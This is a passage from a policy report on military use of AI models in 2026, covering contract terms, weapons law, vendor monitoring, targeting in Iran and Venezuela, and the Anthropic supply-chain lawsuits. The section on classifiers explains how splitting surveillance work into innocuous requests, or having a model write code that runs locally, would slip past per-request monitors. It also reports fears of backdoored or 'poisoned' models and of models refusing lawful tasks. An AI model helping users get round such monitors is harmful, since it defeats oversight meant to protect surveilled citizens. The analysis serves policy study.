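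Critics, including Amodei, reply that the law has fallen behind the technology. Analyzing ten million people's movements used to take so many analysts that no statute had to forbid it. Warren argues that a standard of all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. The June memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this doesn't cover surveillance that is lawful because no one has legislated on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

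Another objection to the "any lawful use" clause is that the customer interprets the law, often in secret. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, relying on a reading of the Patriot Act that a secret court had accepted. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013. In 2015, a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the Act did not authorise it. Under a lawful-use clause, a supplier could have helped to run that programme in good faith. A flat ban on mass surveillance would have given the supplier grounds to object regardless of the government's legal opinion, provided it knew how the government was using its model.

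Policy can change faster than law, and with less notice. The June memorandum rescinded its Biden-era predecessor and the associated guidance, with a classified annex to follow within 90 days. A company that agrees to follow policy may therefore be agreeing to rules it has not seen. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum settled who controls a deployed system but deferred the rules on weapons.

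Companies may also find it harder to ask for any other terms. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum itself refers to companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy, but doesn't mention usage limits by name.

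Even so, companies are not good substitutes for legislators, because a board can drop a prohibition as easily as adopt one, and OpenAI and Google have both dropped prohibitions. Critics have a stronger case for better law than for leaving the matter to suppliers. If better laws were passed, a lawful-use clause would even help, because each new statute would apply to every supplier's model at once.

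### The law in late 2026

Congress has so far done more to learn about autonomous weapons than to restrict them. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. This requirement does not stop the department from waiving its own rules.

The department had until early September 2026 to revise the directive, and it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A week after the White House ordered the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a hurried update could pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

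The Senate Armed Services Committee made the most detailed proposal in its June draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

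Senator Mark Kelly contributed the defense bill's provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's draft still urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that they work, though the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

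These rules would affect both worked examples. The drone would still be legal, but its makers would have to meet requirements that the department could no longer waive at will. OpenAI could more easily argue that the law "requires human control". The location data would be less affected, because the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

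Two bills before the U.S. Congress define autonomous weapon systems in slightly different words, and the difference could decide which systems the law covers. S. 4697 defines one as a system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, while S. 4656 requires that it can "select and engage" them. Because of the word "or", the first definition could include an armed drone whose model only identifies targets, even if a person decides whether to fire, while the second would exclude that drone.

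The House Armed Services Committee's text took a different approach, with one section on the rapid deployment of AI models and another on updating policy for autonomous systems. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put firm limits in the final bill. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the Senate committee's draft and the version the House passed in July. Their announcement does not describe what happened to the AI provisions, and the text is not binding until it becomes law.

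Warren has meanwhile tried to find out how the department already uses AI. She wrote to Hegseth on 23 March and again on 6 July. In the second letter, she asked whether AI helps to select targets at any stage and whether the department uses it to analyse bulk data on Americans. She set a deadline of 20 July, but the department does not have to answer a letter from one senator.

Governments have also discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014, in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The United States and Russia have opposed a binding agreement. A nonbinding text would not change what "lawful" means in a Pentagon contract, and a treaty would generally bind the United States only if it joined.

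## What a company can see and stop after delivery

A company that forbids a use in its contract still has to detect violations. Its chances of doing so depend less on the contract's wording than on who operates the computers running the model.

### The path of a request

The best-documented route is the one that took Claude to US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East. Staff there work in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding targets and planning strikes. Claude was only one part of that larger system, as Defense One (2026) points out. Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure software and the cloud that hosted the model, under a 2024 deal that Fortune (2026) describes. (The Pentagon has since said that it no longer uses Claude.)

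Suppose an intelligence officer wanted a summary of everything the command had on a military compound. The request would have travelled roughly as follows:

1. The officer asks for the summary in Maven.
2. Maven collects the relevant reports and sends them to Claude with an instruction.
3. A monitor on the classified network gives the prompt a risk score and stores it.
4. Claude writes the summary or refuses, depending on its training.
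5. Maven shows the summary alongside satellite images, radar and other data, and may suggest the compound as a target.
6. Officers check the target, and a commander decides whether to attack.

Albergotti (2026) describes a similar division of labour in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Claude scanned and summarised documents, while Maven could suggest targets, rank them and calculate the fuel and munitions needed for a strike.

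Anthropic could not observe any of these steps. It could influence only Claude's answers, and only beforehand, through training. The government did not dispute this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which found that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is in use. Anthropic can't read the monitor's risk scores either, so the only limit left is its usage policy, which is purely contractual.

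The Pentagon had earlier claimed the opposite. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). By August the government had largely abandoned its claim, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. (The appeals court nevertheless regards Anthropic's training of new versions as a form of control.)

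The facts that cleared Anthropic of being a potential saboteur also meant that it could not enforce its own red lines. It could ask its partners what was happening, complain if it heard of a breach, or withhold the next model. In February 2026 a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied with Anthropic's policy. Since Anthropic could not read any prompts, that confidence must have rested largely on what its partners and the department told it.

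### OpenAI's cloud and classifiers

OpenAI tried to keep more control. In its February announcement, it said it would supply its models to the department only through the cloud, run its own safety stack, and have cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort prompts or answers into categories such as "allowed" and "suspicious". The company says it can update them and use them to "independently verify" that the department respects OpenAI's red lines.

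Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had outlined part of this plan to his staff before the deal. He wanted the contract to exclude uses that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as autonomous offensive weapons. A source told Axios that the company also wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real use (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Anthropic could not do anything similar with a Claude model already in service.

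A weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link can't depend on a distant data centre. It needs a model on board, which engineers call "edge" deployment. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require this, and that a cloud-only model therefore can't power them. Some support comes from a New York Times report, mentioned by The Intercept, about fully autonomous drones whose software ran on Nvidia chips. But a weapon with a dependable link could in principle take instructions from a remote model, and a cloud model can also help choose targets hours before a launch.

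It is unclear how much of this design the department accepted. Days after OpenAI announced the deal, Connie LaRossa, who leads its national security policy, said the safeguards' terms were "still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that open questions, including the technical safeguards, were to be settled during a three-month implementation period. The government later blacked out the contract's section on oversight. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), the public has to take the word of OpenAI and Hegseth.

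A company can also have safety filters that it does not control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

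| Point on the path | Anthropic, with Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Cannot see it | Runs classifiers; how much its staff can read is not public |
| Warnings about misuse | Cannot read the risk scores | Can update the classifiers that produce them |
| The answer | Can shape it only through earlier training | Also has a safety stack, which could presumably block it |
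| A model in service | Cannot change it or switch it off | Keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack |
| The officer's decision | Cannot see it | Cannot see it, unless cleared staff are present |
| A breach of contract | Can complain if it finds out, or withhold later models | Can end the contract if it finds out |

### What a classifier would miss

A classifier is best at catching overt requests. If an analyst pastes in location records and asks which Americans attended a protest, a reasonably good classifier should flag the request. It could also flag an account that looks up thousands of people in an hour.

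The office that bought location data on ten million phones, in the earlier example, could avoid this by splitting up the work. It could ask the model to do four things on different days:

- put a table of times and coordinates into a standard format
- find where each device spends most nights
- match those places to street addresses
- list the devices that were inside a certain area on a certain afternoon

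A delivery company might make all of these requests. None of them has to mention Americans or politics, so a classifier that checks each one separately would probably pass them all. To catch this, OpenAI would need to connect requests made on different days, and perhaps by different people. Even that would fail if the office asked the model to write a program for the whole job and then ran it on the office's own computers, because OpenAI's classifier would have processed only one request for fairly ordinary code.

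Any search for rare misuse in heavy traffic produces many false alarms, and making the classifier more sensitive produces more. Suppose, for illustration, that a command sends a million prompts a day, of which 100 are forbidden. If the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day along with 90 genuine ones. Someone with a security clearance would have to sort through them all, and many of the permitted prompts would concern surveillance of foreigners, which looks much like the forbidden use.

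### "Safety theater"

Amodei made a related criticism in a 27 February memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published the following week. He called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model can't determine whether a person will review its answer, whether the data describe Americans or foreigners, or whether the customer obtained the data with consent. Users can often get past a refusal by lying about the data.

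In the memo, he also complained that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir assumed Anthropic only needed something to placate unhappy employees. That complaint may not apply to OpenAI's safeguards, since a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans told The Decoder that the company isn't working with Palantir for the department.

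Amodei's technical argument holds up well, because the facts that decide whether a use crosses a red line are often missing from the prompt. This is true even though he was attacking a competitor that had just taken over his company's customer, and called some of its public statements lies. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised after the memo leaked.

OpenAI had argued in its announcement, before the memo became public, that its red lines were more enforceable than its competitors' because several layers protected them. If one layer misses something, another may catch it. For example, a cleared engineer who works with a unit could learn where the unit's data came from, which no classifier could work out from the prompt.

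OpenAI has the stronger argument on enforcement. Even if Amodei's 20% estimate is right, that is more than Anthropic had, and his objection that a model lacks context applies to Claude too. His criticism is more damaging if a company accepts looser terms because it relies on weak safeguards. Anthropic had no way to detect a breach of its contract. OpenAI may be able to detect some breaches, but its prohibitions are less clear than Anthropic's were, which leaves more room to dispute whether a particular use is a breach.

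### Venezuela: a disputed question

Three episodes in early 2026 show how these arrangements worked in military operations. In January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid itself, not only to prepare for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal also reported that the military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

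Claude therefore probably played some part in the raid, but nobody has established what it did. Axios could not confirm its role, and noted that the military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel were killed.

The aftermath did more damage to Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon than the raid itself. A senior official told Axios that the company had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, which suggested that it might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The Journal's sources said that an Anthropic employee had asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model, according to Straight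 Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, reported that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval.

These accounts could all be partly true, because a question about how the model performed might have seemed "technical" to one side and critical to the other. In its order, the court appears to discuss the same episode, though it does not name the raid. It notes that the government's record does not show whether the Anthropic executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the morality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the department that he did not object to the use.

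Even so, Michael cited the question in his memorandum as something that made Anthropic a greater risk. He also wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" the use, so both sides agreed that nobody had broken the rules. A supplier that can't see how its customer uses a model has to ask, and a customer that treats the question as hostile can discourage the supplier from asking again.

### Targeting in the Iran war

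The evidence that the military used Claude in Iran is much better. The United States began attacking Iran on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and battle simulations. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions.

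It is harder to say how much of the targeting Claude did. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. But Maven contains a good deal of software besides Claude. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* describes Claude as closely integrated into Pentagon systems and reliant on the Pentagon's own data.

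Central Command says it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that number alone doesn't show which program or person proposed them. Anthropic can't determine this either, because it cannot see the prompts. The public evidence supports only the claim that Claude helped staff process information in a system they used to choose targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including an estimated 120 children. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian base that American forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources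 gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account.

The Times also reported that investigators were checking whether AI models or other data programs had contributed. According to Futurism, officials told the newspaper that, whatever the investigators found, the cause was "human error". A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists over many years. They thought the compound had probably long been on such a list, and that analysts had missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images. A later Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, added that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note never reached the right people because the military's systems weren't connected.

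Most of this evidence suggests that the cause was old data rather than Claude, but it doesn't rule out that a model summarised the outdated file or moved the compound up a list. All of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and leaks. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not formally released its findings by 2 July.

In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing" and said Anthropic had no access and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said the use hadn't violated the company's policies, because he thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed.

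The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that the CEO can't know whether the military followed a principle if he doesn't know how it used the model. That is a little unfair, since he said only that he thought it had, and American procedures do require people to approve such strikes. But he was relying on what he knew of those procedures and had no way to observe what happened.

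### What a human decision leaves open

Amodei was probably right about the red lines. Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions applies if a model finds a building, summarises the intelligence on it and recommends a weapon, and an officer then approves the attack. This is true even if the model's summary was wrong, and regardless of how many people die. When Bloomberg asked whether he was comfortable with Claude's part in hitting more targets, Amodei said that a stronger military deters wars and that policy had to stay with military decision-makers.

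He also said that Minab illustrated why the principle that humans should decide is so important. To critics of the strike, it seems to show the opposite, because people apparently did make the final decision and still attacked a school. A person can correct a mistaken recommendation only if they have time to check it and information the system lacks, so an officer's approval adds very little if the officer consults the same outdated database.

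Speed makes this worse. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. That average gives an idea of the load, but not of how long anyone spent on a single strike, because many people work on targets at once and staff had prepared some of them long before. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that human decisions could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, supports military AI but worries that officers will use the time it saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

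Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that would give the operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think. The rule might stop an operator from approving an obvious mistake. It would not have helped in Minab if the screen showed a military compound, because five seconds isn't enough time to discover that the data are out of date.

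OpenAI's safeguards would probably not have prevented such a strike either. A classifier would not flag a request to summarise files on an enemy base, and human approval would satisfy the contract. If OpenAI's staff can read the records, the company might be able to check afterwards whether its model had handled the target. But it might not be able to tell the public, because the records would be classified.

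## How the US government penalised a company that refused its terms

Anthropic's two limits had force only as contract terms, but the government declared the company a national security risk after it insisted on them. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions within a month of each other. The lawsuits also made public much of what the two sides had written in private.

### Three months of talks, three days' notice

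The dispute began with the GenAI.mil talks of autumn 2025, in which Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael argued about these bans by email and exchanged draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

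The emails were polite. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail and said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it preferred. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases".

Both sides were blunter in public. In January Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause a general requirement, and the press quoted him as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published his essay on red lines the same month and discussed them in an interview with The New York Times on 12 February. In their emails, he and Michael both complained about the publicity.

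Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and never suggested that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. The government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

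It is hard to see how both threats could have been sincere, since the first made sense only if Claude was too dangerous to keep and the second only if the department could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

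Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. In a preliminary ruling in March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) said the two orders would, for example, have prevented the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website and excluded a firm from defence contracting if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude.

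Agencies began to obey within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

The formal finding came afterwards. Michael's memorandum giving the reasons bears the date of Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. (The district court dates this order to 5 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows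 the appeals court's opinion, puts it on 6 March.)

The letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal but did not include the department's full reasoning. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its opening brief that it did not receive one of the two determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### The legal instruments

The simplest option was to stop buying. The government can generally choose its suppliers, and nobody in the case disputed that the department could replace Claude. But under the Constitution, an agency can't end a contract to punish a supplier for speaking on a matter of public concern, unless its interests as a customer outweigh the supplier's right to speak. To bar the supplier from future work as well, the agency normally has to follow a debarment procedure that gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond.

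The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work when he considers it necessary for national defence. It is less clear whether he could use it to make a company supply a product on terms it has never offered, or retrain a model to behave differently. Hegseth never tested this, because he carried out his other threat.

He designated Anthropic under two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. It applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The secretary may exclude a supplier if there is a risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing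 that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which other measures he considered. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute gives the supplier no right to a hearing beforehand.

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. An agency head who finds such a risk may refuse to contract with the supplier and stop contractors from using the product in work for the agency. As with § 3252, the agency head must find that exclusion is necessary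 and that milder measures would not be enough. The supplier must also get notice and a chance to respond, but the agency head can postpone both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the statute as rarely used.

Neither statute allows the secretary to bar contractors from all dealings with a company. The government conceded in court that Hegseth's order to do so had no statutory basis. Its lawyers argued that he could not have meant it literally, because he lacked the authority. The court answered that he had told thousands of firms to comply "effective immediately" and had never withdrawn the order. It added that the department could enforce the order quietly by not renewing the firms' contracts.

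### The government's reasons

In his four-page memorandum, Michael described the risk as growing in stages during the negotiations. At first the two sides had only a technical and commercial disagreement. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It rose further when the company took the dispute to the press, and finally when one of its leaders questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, apparently the raid in Venezuela. By then, Michael wrote, Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat".

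He explained in a later declaration to the court that by "an approval role" he meant the phone call Anthropic would have required before allowing an exception to a red line. The district court saw this only as an offer of exceptions, but a commander could reasonably object to asking a private company for permission in the middle of an attack.

The technical worry was that nobody can tell from a large language model's code what it will do. Michael called Claude a "black box" and argued that an unfriendly supplier could hide biases in it. On 17 March he went further and said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had denied having any access to models in service, he discussed only the risk from updates in his next declaration. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time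 access was not the department's "true concern". They feared instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The narrower fear has some basis, because developers shape how a model behaves and a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But this is true of every supplier, so the government had to explain why Anthropic was worse than the others. It said that it no longer trusted the company.

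### The California ruling: retaliation

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that answer. In her order of 27 August 2026, she found that Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation were all unlawful retaliation for speech.

Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that this speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government could then win only by proving that it *would* have taken the same measures without that speech, not merely that it *could* have.

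Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The two bans had been in Anthropic's terms for about two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. The government punished Anthropic one day after Amodei's public refusal.

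The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and the trouble started only when his company rejected the clause. Lin found that this argument did not fit the government's others. Its lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, in which case signing the clause would not have removed the danger. She also pointed out that Michael was still trying to close a deal after he had called the company hostile.

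The ultimatum of 24 February counts against Lin's account of the motive, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement and tied it expressly to the contract. Lin noted, however, that newspapers had already been covering the quarrel for weeks by then. The contract dispute also doesn't explain how broad the penalties were, since a disagreement over military terms gave the government no reason to stop a housing agency from using Claude, or a boot manufacturer from buying it for its accounts department. At the hearing in July, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer on whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

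Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The department had also failed to follow the required procedure. Neither the record nor the six identical letters to congressional committees discussed milder measures. The regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The department said a reorganisation had moved the job to his office but had not changed the regulations.

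Lin held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the designation. Notice mattered because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude works, which the company could have corrected in a letter. Anthropic lost only one of its main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, but the agencies that carried out his order had still acted unlawfully. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticised officials for making flimsy allegations and for attacking a business on social media.

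### The Washington ruling: a supplier may be a risk without meaning harm

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under § 4713, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. Anthropic meanwhile asked the department to reconsider. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department refused on 3 June and that the company filed a second petition against that refusal.

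The three judges were already divided at the hearing in May. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao were more worried about the technology. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Katsas and Rao in the majority. Trump appointed both, but the division was not simply partisan, because a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

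In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, noted that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. He added that a question about a recent overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when it was needed.

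These facts are compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic can't access a model in service, because she considered what the company could do to Claude after delivery and Katsas considered what it had built in beforehand. A model that refuses a lawful task because of its training is as useless to a commander as one that somebody has switched off. But this reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, since OpenAI's public model refused far more of the veterans' questions than Anthropic's did in the test by FitzGerald and colleagues. Some of the known refusals to government users also happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which did not have the Pentagon's version of Claude.

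The main legal question was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the judges' arguments. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority wrote that what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On those definitions, a company that trains a model to decline some tasks is manipulating it so as to deny a function.

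Henderson thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considered unreasonable. Under that definition, she argued, such a contractor would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

The law's wording gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often use the earlier words in a list to interpret a catch-all phrase like this. It would also be strange for a law on supply-chain security to cover every product that openly does less than the buyer wants. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on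 a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The constitutional claims also failed. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, and so had not retaliated against the company for supporting AI regulation.

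### How both rulings can stand

The two courts were reviewing different decisions. Lin could not rule on the § 4713 designation, and the appeals court could not rule on the § 3252 designation or the two posts. The statutes also differ, because a company can be "any person" without being an "adversary", and can "manipulate" a product without subverting it. Before the appeals court ruled, the government argued in a filing reported by MLex (2026) that the designations had "different scopes, and different agency processes".

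The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and largely for the reasons in Michael's memorandum. Lin concluded that he was punishing speech, while Katsas concluded that he was responding to the refusal of a contract term. Lin found retaliation in the formal § 3252 papers as well as in the posts, so saying that the posts were retaliation and the § 4713 exclusion was not does not fully reconcile the rulings. The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the government on security. Katsas wrote of the need for "more deference", while Lin thought the fear of sabotage had no articulable basis to which she could defer.

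Neither court has to follow the other, so both rulings remain in force unless a higher authority intervenes. The table shows how the rulings affected each measure in late November 2026.

| Measure | Legal basis | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Ordinary procurement power | Lawful, and undisputed |
| Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude | Defense Production Act | Threatened but never used |
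| Ban on use by all federal agencies | President's order, with no specific statute | Lin held it retaliatory, and most agencies' actions under it unlawful |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Unlawful |
| Exclusion from national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Unlawful |
| Exclusion from the department's supply chain | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld; rehearing requested |

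The Pentagon therefore got what it most needed, the power to keep Claude off its systems and to forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It can't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice that Congress required (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided in the second half of November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

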